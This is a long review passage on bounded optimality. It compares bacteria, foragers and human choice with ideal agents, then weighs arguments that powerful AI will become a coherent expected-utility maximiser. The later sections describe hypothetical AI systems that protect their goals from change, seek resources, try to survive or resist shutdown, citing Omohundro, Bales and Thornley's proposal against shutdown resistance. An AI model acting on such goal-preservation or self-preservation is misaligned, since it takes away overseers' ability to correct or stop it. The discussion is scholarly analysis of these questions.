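Bounded optimality changes the options an agent chooses from, but not how to score them. Russell and Subramanian use the same expected utility in both of their definitions. Lieder and Griffiths say their standard gets its authority from expected utility theory. Even Simon thought that to decide whether one procedure is more rational than another, we usually have to construct a broader criterion that both approximate. For example, we can call $15,000 a good aspiration level for his seller and $19,000 a bad one only because we can work out what each brings in on average.

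None of this requires an agent with unlimited computing power. The two sellers' results are in dollars, so we could compare them without knowing what a perfect seller would get. The bounded view therefore takes its measure of success from the unbounded theory, but it does not need the unbounded agent as a model of how anybody should think. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) deliberately define the problem the mind has to solve somewhat independently of the resources it has for solving it.

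The bounded ideal is a better target for an engineer, and probably a better guide to what a real agent will do, but it loses much of what made ideal agents attractive to study. Premise 4 of the argument is that the ideal is easier to analyse than real agents are, but the best program for a particular machine may be a jumble of special tricks and may contain no explicit utility function. Russell and Subramanian expect its details to be arcane. They speculate that good designs will stay much the same over a fairly wide range of machines, as long as the machines are neither so small that every change in size matters nor so powerful that they can compute the perfect action. If they are right, one could study a bounded ideal without knowing the exact machine. If they are wrong, a claim that people or animals approach their bounded ideal needs a detailed account of what a brain can compute and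 what resources that takes, which nobody yet has.

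## How near organisms and people come to the ideal

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards food by *chemotaxis*, which means following differences in the concentration of a chemical. A team at Yale measured how much information a cell gathers as it swims, calculated the most progress it could make with that information, and compared this with its actual progress.

### A hundredth of a bit per second

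*E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in another direction. It is too small to compare the concentrations of food at its front and back, so it compares the concentration now with that of a moment ago. If the concentration is rising, the cell tends to tumble later, so it slowly drifts towards the food.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, derived a limit on the speed v of this drift. If a cell receives I bits of information per second about how fast the concentration is changing, then

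v/v₀ ≤ F · √(I · ln 2 / 12D)

where v₀ is its swimming speed and D measures how quickly random jostling turns it off course. F depends on how the cell tumbles and is 0.53 for a typical one. A hundredth of a bit per second is enough for a drift of about 6% of swimming speed. That is very little information. Someone who guesses whether a cell is heading up or down the gradient, and is right 56% of the time, has about a hundredth of a bit per guess.

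To measure how much information the cells get, the team stuck hundreds of them to glass, changed the concentration of an attractant by a tenth, and recorded the response of an enzyme that passes the signal on towards the motors. They also recorded the enzyme's random fluctuations at a constant concentration and tracked free-swimming cells in four gradients. In the steepest, the concentration rose by about half over one millimetre. Cells there received about 0.035 bits per second, which allows them to drift at most roughly 2.6 micrometres per second, and they drifted at 1.7. Across the gradients, cells reached 66% of the limit, give or take 5 percentage points. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the limit assumes a cell that reacts instantly to the current rate of change, and a real cell needs time to compare concentrations.

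*E. coli* comes fairly close to an ideal that takes the cell's information as given, but falls far short of one that also counts the information the cell fails to capture. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell pointed out in 1977 that food molecules reach a cell at random, which limits how accurately any cell can sense a concentration. They concluded that bacteria are nearly optimal. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated how much information a perfect observer could get from every arrival at the cell's sensor, and measured how much of it survives in the enzyme. At most 1.4% survives in shallow gradients, and about 10% in steeper ones, where even a poor sensor can detect the direction in which the concentration increases.

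The same cell therefore reaches 66% of one ideal and about 1% of another. The second shortfall is less severe than it sounds, because the speed limit grows only with the square root of the information. Seventy times the information would raise the limit about eightfold. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, reports that in the team's simulations a cell that used every arrival drifted a few times faster than a real one.

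An organism's distance from the ideal also depends on what the ideal observer is allowed to do. An earlier study put a marine bacterium, *Vibrio ordalii*, within a factor of about 6 of the physical limit, assuming that the best possible observer starts afresh every tenth of a second. Mattingly and colleagues object that the signal lasts for about 0.45 seconds, so an observer could average over all of that time. Since accuracy improves with the cube of the averaging time, this change to the ideal alone puts the bacterium about 90 times further from the limit.

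The physical limit was most useful for showing where the noise comes from. The cell's own machinery causes far more of the noise in the enzyme than molecule arrivals do, so arrivals are not the bottleneck. The receptors' position also suggests this, since *E. coli* packs them together, whereas a cell limited by arrivals would do best to spread them evenly over its surface. It is unknown why selection has left so much noise in place. The machinery may have to work across a wide range of concentrations, better sensing may use too much energy, or cells may need to do other things well, such as staying put once they reach the food. Mattingly and colleagues propose testing whether some mutants or unusual individuals come closer to the limit. If they do, no hard constraint holds the others back, and the explanation must be energy use or competing goals. In another version of *Chemotaxing E. coli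 do not count single molecules*, they add that someone might in principle evolve or engineer a much faster swimmer.

Endres suggests that the cells may not need more information. He cites Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola, who argued that bacteria follow a generalist's strategy, which maximizes their minimum uptake across all patterns of food. A cell ideal by that standard would look wasteful in any single gradient. Endres also cautions that the 1% figure relies mainly on information theory, and wants detailed biochemical simulations to check it.

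### When to leave the bush

Animals that eat from scattered patches of food must decide when to leave each patch, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A bird in a berry bush finds fewer and fewer berries the longer it stays, but flying to the next bush takes time. According to Eric Charnov's *marginal value theorem* of 1976, the bird maximises its overall rate of intake by leaving when its current rate falls to the average for the whole habitat, including travel time.

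Suppose a visit of t minutes yields 100(1 − e^(−t/τ)) berries, with τ = 10, and the flight takes T minutes. The best t then solves an equation that *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* uses for laboratory animals:

e^(−t/τ)(T + t + τ) = τ

| Flight between bushes | Best stay | Berries per visit | Berries per minute, flight included |
|---|---|---|---|
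| 5 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 58 | 4.2 |
| 20 minutes | 15.1 minutes | 78 | 2.2 |

The theorem predicts the direction of effects well. Animals do prefer richer patches and stay longer in them. Its quantitative predictions are much less accurate. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, reviewed 26 studies that could show whether animals stayed too long or left too early. Three matched the prediction. In 19, the animals mostly stayed too long, in two they mostly left too early, and in two they did both about equally. One group of bluegill fish overstayed by between 4% and 157%.

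The errors fall mostly on one side, which imprecision alone would not explain, so Nonacs concluded that the theorem leaves out something fundamental. He suggested that it may omit the other things animals do while they eat, such as watching for predators or mates, or the way their needs change with hunger. He calculated the best policy for a simulated animal that could starve or be eaten. The animal had a 5% chance of dying on each journey, and a new patch was most dangerous on arrival, because a patch where it had already spent time without being attacked was probably safe. Such an animal does best to stay longer than the theorem predicts.

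More recent experiments have complicated the pattern. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), the optimal stay in a patch was 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long. The rats overstayed on average in every condition. Their first visits in a session were close to the optimum or shorter, but later visits grew longer, until some were nearly twice the optimal length. In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* (2023), rats stayed too long when the delay between patches was short, but left too early when it was long. Laboratory rats face no predators, so predation could explain their overstaying only as a habit inherited from wild ancestors.

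The bird with the five-minute flight gets 4.2 berries a minute if it leaves at the best time, after 8.6 minutes. If it stays 50% too long, it still gets 4.05, a loss of less than 5%, but if it leaves 4.3 minutes too early, it loses more than 11%. An animal can thus perform close to the ideal even when its behaviour is far from it. If the bird can't time its departure more accurately than 4.3 minutes either way, it should aim to stay about 10 minutes. Perhaps foragers overstay to allow for their own poor timing.

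### Can an optimality model fail?

That last explanation was easy to invent, and Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked explanations of this kind in 1979. They complained that biologists assume natural selection has optimised each trait, and when a trait turns out not to be optimal, add constraints or trade-offs until the trait counts as optimal. They also complained that when one such explanation fails, biologists try another and rarely consider that the trait might be a by-product of how the body grows or an accident of history. Critics of resource-rational analysis make much the same complaint about psychology.

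Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that this mistakes what the models are for. Biologists who use them assume that animals are optimal, rather than testing it, and test their ideas about what the animal can do and what selection favours. Parker had measured how long male dung flies copulate, a decision that can be modelled in the same way as the berry bush, with females as the patches. In Nonacs's survey, the flies stop 14% too soon. On Parker and Maynard Smith's view, biologists should respond to that gap by looking for something missing from the model, such as a drawback to staying. *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses*, a course page from UC Santa Cruz, also defends starting with the simplest model and elaborating it step by step.

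The reply works if biologists test each new constraint on new behaviour, as Lieder and Griffiths recommend for psychology, and some foraging results make such tests possible. The marginal value theorem does not include hunger, but blue jays overstay more if they have eaten beforehand, which supports the idea that an animal's state matters. Starlings and pigeons stay longer after one long journey even when the average journey is unchanged. This suggests that they follow a rule of thumb that relies on the latest experience, whereas the theorem uses the long-run average.

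But as with resource-rational analysis, a good fit is no evidence that organisms approach an ideal if the model assumed that they do. The *E. coli* experiments are better evidence because the team measured the cell's information separately, before asking how well the cell used it, so the result could have been low, such as 5%.

### Sight and touch

In the study of perception, an *ideal observer* is a hypothetical perceiver that gets the same noisy signals as a person and makes the best possible use of them. The best-known success of this method concerns people who judge the size of an object by looking at it and holding it at the same time. If the two senses err independently and neither is biased, the most precise estimate is a weighted average, in which each sense's weight is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of its error. The combined error is

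σ_both = √( σ_sight² σ_touch² / (σ_sight² + σ_touch²) )

Suppose a block looks 54 millimetres tall and feels 59, and touch has a typical error of 4 millimetres. The ideal estimate then depends on how well the person can see:

| Error of sight | Weight of sight | Combined estimate | Error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 80% | 55 mm | 1.8 mm |
| 4 mm | 50% | 56.5 mm | 2.8 mm |
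| 8 mm | 20% | 58 mm | 3.6 mm |

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge that they could see, feel, or both. They made the picture noisier in steps and measured how precise each sense was alone. They used only those measurements to predict how people would weigh the two senses together and how precise the combined judgment would be. They also made the ridge look slightly taller or shorter than it felt, to see which sense people were following. People shifted from sight to touch as the picture got noisier, much as the formula requires.

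This is a far stricter test than the foraging models faced, because once the experimenters had measured each sense, they had nothing left to adjust. The task isn't trivial either, because the brain has to keep changing the weights. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* points out that the reliability of each sense changes from moment to moment with the object and the viewing conditions. *Optimal integration of intraneural somatosensory feedback with visual information* reports a single case of the same skill with touch signals fed directly into a nerve, a source of information that evolution can't have prepared anyone to use.

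Precision alone would have been weak evidence that people give the senses the ideal weights. If someone with the better eyesight in the table's first row gave sight a weight of 90% instead of the ideal 80%, their typical error would grow only from 1.79 to 1.84 millimetres, which few experiments could detect. Ignoring touch would raise it only to 2 millimetres. Combining the senses helps most when they are equally reliable, and even then the error is only about 30% smaller than with one sense alone.

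Many experiments have found people giving one sense too much weight. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* lists these and other failures, such as searching a scene poorly when rewards differ between locations. It also says that the earlier studies could not tell whether people used the wrong rule or the right rule with noisy arithmetic. People do worse still when there are more than two possible answers. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, found in four experiments that most of the information in the sensory signal is lost before the decision. In judgements that involve more thinking than seeing, people make errors such as guessing a stranger's occupation from a description while ignoring how common each occupation is. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* attributes the difference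 between these judgements and perception to people's failure to allow for the noise in their own reasoning.

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed eight classes of suboptimal decision, including badly placed thresholds, poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and misplaced confidence. They urged their field to stop emphasising whether behaviour is optimal and to build detailed models that explain behaviour across many tasks. "Are people optimal?" is a poor question because the literature is large enough to support either a yes or a no, depending on which tasks one chooses. Researchers still have reason to calculate the optimum, though. In later experiments, Rahnev diagnosed a loss of information, which requires a standard for comparison. Mattingly and colleagues say they could locate the bottleneck in *E. coli* only because they had first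 derived the physical limit.

### How consistent people's choices are

An experimenter can measure the right answer to a question about size or speed, but preferences have no such answer to measure. So economists judge how near someone comes to maximising a utility function only by whether her choices are consistent with one another.

Suppose a shopper buys 3 apples and 2 pears one day. The next day the prices have swapped, and she buys 2 apples and 3 pears.

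| Prices | Cost of 3 apples and 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples and 3 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Apples €2, pears €1 | **€8 (bought)** | €7 |
| Apples €1, pears €2 | €7 | **€8 (bought)** |

On each day she could have bought the other day's basket and kept €1, so she seems to prefer the first basket on the first day and the second basket on the second. If she likes having more, no utility function fits both choices. Her choices break the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, which forbids such cycles, however many purchases they involve. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite set of choices that satisfies the axiom fits some utility function.

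Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly someone breaks the rule. We suppose she had only a fraction e of her budget each time, and find the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. With 7/8 of €8 she would have had €7, exactly the price of the other basket, so neither choice would still show a strict preference. Her index is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. Someone whose choices never conflict scores 1. The shopper's inconsistency wastes roughly an eighth of her money.

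Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this test to 1,182 adults from a sample of Dutch households. Each made 25 decisions on a computer, dividing points between two accounts at varying rates of exchange and knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The computer then picked one decision and paid 25 cents a point. The average index was 0.881, very close to the shopper's. In an earlier experiment at Berkeley, students and staff had averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 decisions and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

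People with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points above people with low incomes, and the young scored 5.1 points above the old. Among 517 households with the necessary data, a score one standard deviation higher for the person in charge of the finances was associated with 18% more wealth, after the economists controlled for income, education and other characteristics. The figure stayed between 15% and 19% in the main variations of their analysis. The result suggests that closeness to this ideal also matters outside the experiment. Choi and colleagues read it as evidence that the index captures an ability to make good decisions, though they could not rule out every other explanation.

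This ideal is very undemanding, though. Somebody who puts every point into the first account, whatever the rate, scores a perfect 1. If all her points would buy 100 in the second account and only 50 in the first, she takes an even chance of 50 over an even chance of 100, which no attitude to risk can justify. About 2.5% of the participants chose almost entirely this way. To catch such errors, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each decision, with the accounts swapped, as if the person had made that choice too, and the average index fell to 0.733. The test also leaves out most of what von Neumann and Morgenstern required, including their independence axiom, so a perfect score doesn't show that someone maximises expected utility.

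A high score is also weak evidence of how an agent makes its choices. Choi and colleagues note that people may be consistent because the problem is too hard for them and they fall back on a simple rule, in which case their choices may not reveal their real preferences. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, even this worm, which has 302 neurons, chooses as if it were maximising utility when both the kinds and the amounts of food vary. Researchers now apply the same index to language models, which could equally score highly by following a simple rule.

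### Circles that pay

The same worm can also have circular preferences. At a particular set of doses, it prefers the smell of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces this to the way the chemicals interfere with one another inside single sensory neurons. This looks like simply a defect in the worm's sensory system, and testing for transitivity helped to reveal it.

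Other circular preferences may not be defects. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that an animal whose choices maximise its fitness can violate transitivity. Its best choice depends on what it expects later, and an option it turns down today can serve as insurance against a run of bad luck. For example, a bird might do well to gamble on a rich but unreliable food while a steady one stays within reach, but to avoid the same gamble if the alternative is no help in an emergency. The value of the gamble then depends on the option it is paired with, so preferences measured in pairs can form a circle. This doesn't mean that the bird would keep giving something up to go around the circle, as Yudkowsky's passenger does by paying to travel between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose, because each pair of options gives the bird a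 different future.

The time an option takes has a similar effect. John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston published a related result in 2014. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* illustrates it with a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose house A brings a profit of £20,000 in 3 months and house B £60,000 in 12. If her other opportunities earn £3,000 a month, B brings £24,000 more than they would in the same time and A only £11,000 more, so she buys B. Then a third kind of house starts coming on the market and raises what she can earn elsewhere to £5,000 a month. B now brings no more than her other opportunities would and A brings £5,000 more, so she should buy A. An observer who saw only the two purchases would say that an irrelevant option had reversed her preference, as the Lanzhou noodles reversed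 the preference of Aronowitz's diner.

In both cases the agent maximises something, and the inconsistency disappears once the observer describes the options fully, including their time and consequences. But the observer has to know what to include, because an index computed from the wrong description measures the observer's ignorance as well as the agent's faults. If the observer may redescribe the options after seeing the choices, almost any behaviour can be made consistent, which is the same complaint Gould and Lewontin made.

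Fitness may be a poor candidate for the quantity that organisms come close to maximising. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that population geneticists distrust the idea that selection maximises fitness, although many other biologists still think organisms behave as if they were trying to maximise it. One difficulty is that an organism's fitness often depends on its competitors. If it did not, and strain A outgrew strain C by 10% while strain B outgrew C by 4%, A should outgrow B by about 6%. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) reports strains for which such predictions were typically off by up to around 20% in either direction, depending partly on which strain was common and which was rare, so no single number per strain could predict all the results. One can still say how close a bacterium comes to swimming towards its food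 as well as possible, but there may be no overall ideal to compare it with.

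## The argument that powerful AI will be closer to the ideal than organisms are

Bacteria, rats and people come close to an ideal in some tasks and fall well short of it in others. Many of those who study ideal agents expect powerful AI to come closer than any organism, so they think the ideal is a better guide to such systems than animals or people are. Their argument has three premises:

- Powerful AI systems will have gone through a strong process of improvement, whether through engineers, competition or their own efforts.
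- An agent that departs from the ideal loses something by its own standards, so a process that improves agents tends to remove such departures.
- AI systems are free of some limits that biology imposes, such as the size of a skull or the speed of a nerve.

According to this argument, AI systems will get closer to the ideal as they become more capable, and will end up closer to it than evolution has made us.

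### From natural selection to self-repair

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He predicted that advanced AI systems would try to approximate rational economic behaviour, which means maximising expected utility.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro compares AI with evolution. Natural selection and markets both make agents more rational, because competitors benefit from an agent's mistakes. But this pressure works only on weaknesses that some competitor already exploits. An AI system that can examine and rewrite itself can also look for weaknesses nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro expects it to remove them all, if that doesn't take too many resources, and calls a rational economic agent the limit of this process. People try to improve themselves too, for instance with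 cognitive behavioural therapy or drugs, but Omohundro (2008) points out that we don't yet understand our mental "machine code" and can barely change our hardware.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. An attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on its side. His ideal is the best behaviour possible with the resources a system has, and he says that systems become more rational as they acquire more resources. This is more specific than most claims that agents approach an ideal, but he doesn't say how to measure a system's distance from the ideal or how fast the system approaches it.

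Omohundro expects AI systems to converge in structure as well. A system that rewrites itself needs its later versions to serve its present goals, so it has good reason to state those goals explicitly, as a utility function, and to protect them from change. In his example, a robot whose only goal is to win chess games would resist attempts to make it play draughts too, because it would then play less chess.

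*The basic AI drives* shows that an AI system with such a goal could turn itself into a utility maximiser, since every step would help it achieve the goal. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of the paper, accepts this but objects that more assumptions are needed to show that AI systems in general would do so. It proposes humans as possible counterexamples, on the grounds that an AI system could have any motivation a human has. People do improve themselves, but few set out to make all their preferences consistent.

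### Errors that nobody can foresee

Early chess programs had peculiar habits that an observer could trace to their algorithms, while modern ones seem to humans to simply play good moves. Yudkowsky uses this example to suggest that stronger agents may be less idiosyncratic. He gives a more exact notion in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, where an agent is *efficient* relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict.

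If an agent's beliefs are efficient relative to yours, you can't predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligent system need not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate. Share prices in a busy market have a similar property over short periods. They can be badly wrong, but hardly anybody can reliably predict which way they will move. For actions, efficiency means that the agent's strategy serves its goals at least as well as any strategy you can think of.

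Yudkowsky uses this idea against predictions based on people or companies. If somebody claims that an AI system built to make paperclips would do X because a human in its position would, he rejects the claim whenever anyone can name a strategy that yields more paperclips. He also rejects companies as a guide to superintelligence. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years. Because outsiders could see the mistake, the company was not efficient.

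Efficiency depends on the observer, so it is different from closeness to the ideal. An ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient and assume that its strange moves are good, but a stronger program may still find mistakes in them. If an AI system is efficient relative to all of humanity, we can't predict its remaining errors, but they could be numerous and large.

A commenter on Arbital objects that few arguments about superintelligence need such a strong assumption, because a system can be dangerous even if it is smarter than us in only some ways. The commenter also thinks that an idealised company is a better starting point for thinking about AI than an idealised human, though neither is great. The respondent concedes that people often assume efficiency when a weaker property would do.

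### A money pump, step by step

The premise that departures from the ideal harm an agent relies mainly on *money pumps*, sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap anything for something she prefers. She starts with A and 30 in cash. A dealer offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and she pays 1 each time. She now has A again and 27 in cash. After ten such cycles, she has A and no cash.

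She can protect herself by working backwards if she knows that exactly three offers are coming. She would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with A. She prefers C to A, so she will refuse the second offer. She therefore pays 1 for C, a price she was willing to pay, and stops there.

Other money pumps work on people who plan ahead. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson discusses several in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In a simple one, someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She can pay 1 for A now, or wait. If she waits, she can take B for free, or wait again and then choose between A and C, both free. She foresees that she would choose C over A at the last step, so she would take B at the second step. Since she prefers A to B, she pays 1 for A now, although she could have had it for free by waiting.

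Many people have preferences that a dealer could exploit in a similar way. Yudkowsky illustrates this on Arbital with a version of the *Allais paradox*. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first with each chance of winning divided by ten, so these preferences violate the independence axiom.

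To exploit them, a dealer rolls two ten-sided dice and offers a prize only if the first shows 9. A switch, initially set to $1 million, determines which gamble she gets. She pays a cent to move it to $5 million. If the first die shows 9, she now chooses between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another cent to move it back. She always loses at least one cent and never gets a better prize than if she had left the switch alone.

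### Ways to escape the pump

She can avoid this loss without changing her preferences. If she decides at the start to play for the $5 million, and sticks to that plan after the first die shows 9, she pays one cent and gets the gamble she wanted. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*. Critics can object that she has to choose something she likes less at the moment of decision, but no dealer can exploit her.

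An agent can also have *incomplete* preferences, meaning that it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. For example, someone might be unable to decide between working as a lawyer for $50,000 and working as a teacher. If she were exactly indifferent, cutting the lawyer's salary by $1,000 would make her prefer teaching, but she still can't decide. She might therefore trade the lawyer's job at $50,000 for the teacher's, then trade that for the lawyer's job at $49,000, and end up $1,000 worse off.

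The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that such an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the lawyer's job at $50,000, she refuses it at $49,000. Her preferences are still incomplete, so they violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but she doesn't lose anything.

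In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) examines each step from money pumps to utility-maximising AI. He suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes, because he wants to know which model fits an AI system's behaviour, while Thornley asks whether the system will actually decide by maximising expected utility. After the first swap, for example, the job-seeker behaves like somebody who prefers teaching to the lower-paid lawyer's job.

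Bales finds another gap in the argument, because nobody has devised a money pump for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates the axiom might pay a cent to avoid any risk of some catastrophe, however small. That may be strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. For instance, a system designed to reduce suffering might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler could promise it infinite benefits for £100, but the system would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

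Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have incomplete preferences, with no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they don't resist shutdown. Yudkowsky thinks it might be possible, though difficult, to build an incoherent agent if safety required one. The designers would have to overcome both the pressures that produced the agent and any attempts it made to become coherent.

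### Is coherence worth the cost?

Even if every axiom had its own money pump, Bales doubts that AI systems would become fully coherent. He points to company boards, which face ruthless competition but often decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

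Two of the three directors prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board therefore has circular preferences, although each director's preferences are consistent. Boards continue to make decisions this way, presumably because the circularity rarely does serious harm or because voting has other advantages.

To exploit an agent's circular preferences, someone has to know about them, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, only someone who has the mineral can exploit them. A swindler can cheat even a perfectly coherent agent with false information, or threaten it with force. Developers might therefore protect an AI system better by teaching it to recognise fraud than by making its preferences more consistent.

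Suppose an agent meets a money pump once in every 1,000 decisions and loses 3 each time. Its average loss is 0.003 per decision. If checking whether its preferences are circular costs 0.01 per decision, the agent does better not to check. Checking is worthwhile only if pumps turn up more than once in 300 decisions. Omohundro's condition that repairs must not be too expensive is therefore important. Cheaper computing makes such checks more worthwhile, which supports his argument. But a more intelligent agent may also have more detailed preferences about a more complicated world, and these are harder to keep consistent. Bales mentions this as a possible reason why humans violate the axioms in various ways, while many other animals at least approximately satisfy them.

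An agent with circular preferences may not want to build a consistent successor. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, while its consistent successor would prefer A to C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, even though the first system prefers C.

Yudkowsky claims less than full coherence, and he lists exceptions even to that. An inconsistency that does no damage may never be worth removing. A system with limited computing power might give a theorem a probability of 30%, then give the theorem and a helpful lemma together 40%, because the lemma suggested a proof. Developers might also build a powerful system by running known algorithms on huge amounts of hardware without letting the system improve itself. Finally, there may be an unknown alternative that is better than expected utility.

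Bales ends with a weaker version of the argument, which is that AI systems will tend towards behaviour that others can't exploit, especially in situations that they encounter often and where exploitation is a serious risk. This supports some use of the ideal, but it doesn't establish that AI systems' remaining departures from it will be smaller than ours.

### The robot that only twitches

Even if we knew that an AI system would be coherent, we might be able to predict little about what it will do. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepts that powerful agents should appear coherent to us, because they could notice any failure of coherence that we could. But he argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of expected utility if its utility is 1 for a history in which it twitches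 at every moment and 0 for any other.

The same move can explain away a money pump. Bales considers someone who trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Perhaps she wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Then each trade got her what she wanted at the time and was worth the penny she paid.

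We can call her trades a loss only if we assume something about what she cares about. If she cares only about her money and which fruit she ends up with, no utility function fits her behaviour. Yudkowsky similarly assumes that his taxi passenger consistently wants money. Defenders can therefore limit the argument to agents with goals about outcomes in the world, such as winning chess games or making paperclips. This excludes the twitching robot, but they then need a separate reason to expect powerful AI to have such goals.

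Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has replied to Shah. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives three main ways coherence arguments could affect an AI system. The system may have an incentive to reform its own preferences, the processes that produce it may favour coherence, and coherent agents may have some advantage over others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced AI need not be coherent or goal-directed, but that if it is at least minimally goal-directed, it will face some pressure to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed.

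That is a plausible answer to the claim that coherence arguments are irrelevant. But "some pressure" is a much weaker claim than convergence, since other pressures may keep an agent far from the ideal.

Restricting the goals further gives stronger predictions. Bales imagines a system whose utility rises by 1 for every chess game it wins, anywhere and at any time. Such a system always has more to gain, so it would probably seek resources and try to survive. But this prediction depends mostly on the assumed goal. He therefore recommends combining expected utility theory with game theory and looser ideas of goal-directedness, instead of looking for one true model of AI.

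### What training selects for

Omohundro was thinking of systems that deliberately redesign themselves, but developers today train neural networks mostly by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its score. If a circular preference never affects the score, gradient descent has no tendency to remove it. *Agency and Coherence* similarly argues that a network learning alone from data is under less pressure to become coherent than an agent surrounded by scheming, coherent rivals, although even gentle pressure adds up over enough training.

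An agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily pursue the numerical objective it was trained on. Levine would like a theory that predicts an agent's effective utility function from its training. Without one, we might correctly predict that a system will be nearly coherent but be wrong about what it will pursue.

Language models first learn to predict human text, and this can work against coherence. Suppose that 60% of writers give inconsistent answers to the two Allais questions. A perfect predictor that wrote new text in the same proportions would also be inconsistent 60% of the time. If it corrected the inconsistency, it would predict people less well. Getting closer to ideal prediction therefore doesn't bring a model closer to ideal choice. Developers then train these models to follow instructions, to have a certain character and to solve problems in mathematics and programming.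 This may remove only some of the inconsistencies, so researchers have to measure how many remain.

AI systems escape some of biology's limits. Engineers can copy them, run them on faster chips and give them more memory, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. But computational intractability affects chips as much as brains. AI systems also lack much of the self-knowledge that Omohundro relied on. Levine writes that even the engineers who design current systems often can't understand the systems' internal reasoning, except by reading the text the systems produce while reasoning. If such a system inspected its own code, it would find billions of numbers that it would have to interpret before it could check whether its preferences were circular.

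An AI system could still help build a better successor, for example by generating training data or discovering better training methods. Bales considers this a likely part of AI development but is unsure whether to expect systems to modify themselves. Such help would make the successor better at its tasks, but more coherent only to the extent that incoherence hurts performance on those tasks.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* goes much further than these objections. It claims that neither humans nor any other animals are strongly coherent and that deep learning is unlikely to produce strong coherence, and it suggests that strong coherence may even be "anti-natural" to general intelligence. On this view, most safety work on strongly coherent agents will be useless for real systems. A commenter replies that most animals are adapted to their local environment and can't build a civilisation, while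 humans, the first species to build one, are now overcoming some of their biases and making hardware more reliable than brains. The commenter sees this as the path to a strongly coherent agent. The absence of such agents in nature doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides can explain it.

### Starting with cells

Researchers who distrust the ideal could start from real systems instead. *"Bottom-up" agent foundations*, a short proposal, describes existing work as "top-down" because it starts with highly idealised agents and gradually makes them more realistic. It proposes modelling the simplest systems that optimise anything, such as viruses, then moving on to cells, many-celled organisms and societies, and finally trying to extrapolate the theory to very powerful agents. Researchers would have plenty of data to test their ideas on and would be studying optimisation as it actually happens.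 Norton likewise studied finite shapes before judging the infinite cylinder.

Even according to the proposal, much of the theory would not carry over to AI, but some of it might, such as the way bodies prevent cancer. A body has to stop any of its cells from multiplying at the expense of the rest. Designers face a similar problem when they build an AI system out of many smaller agents, each of which might pursue its own goal instead of the system's.

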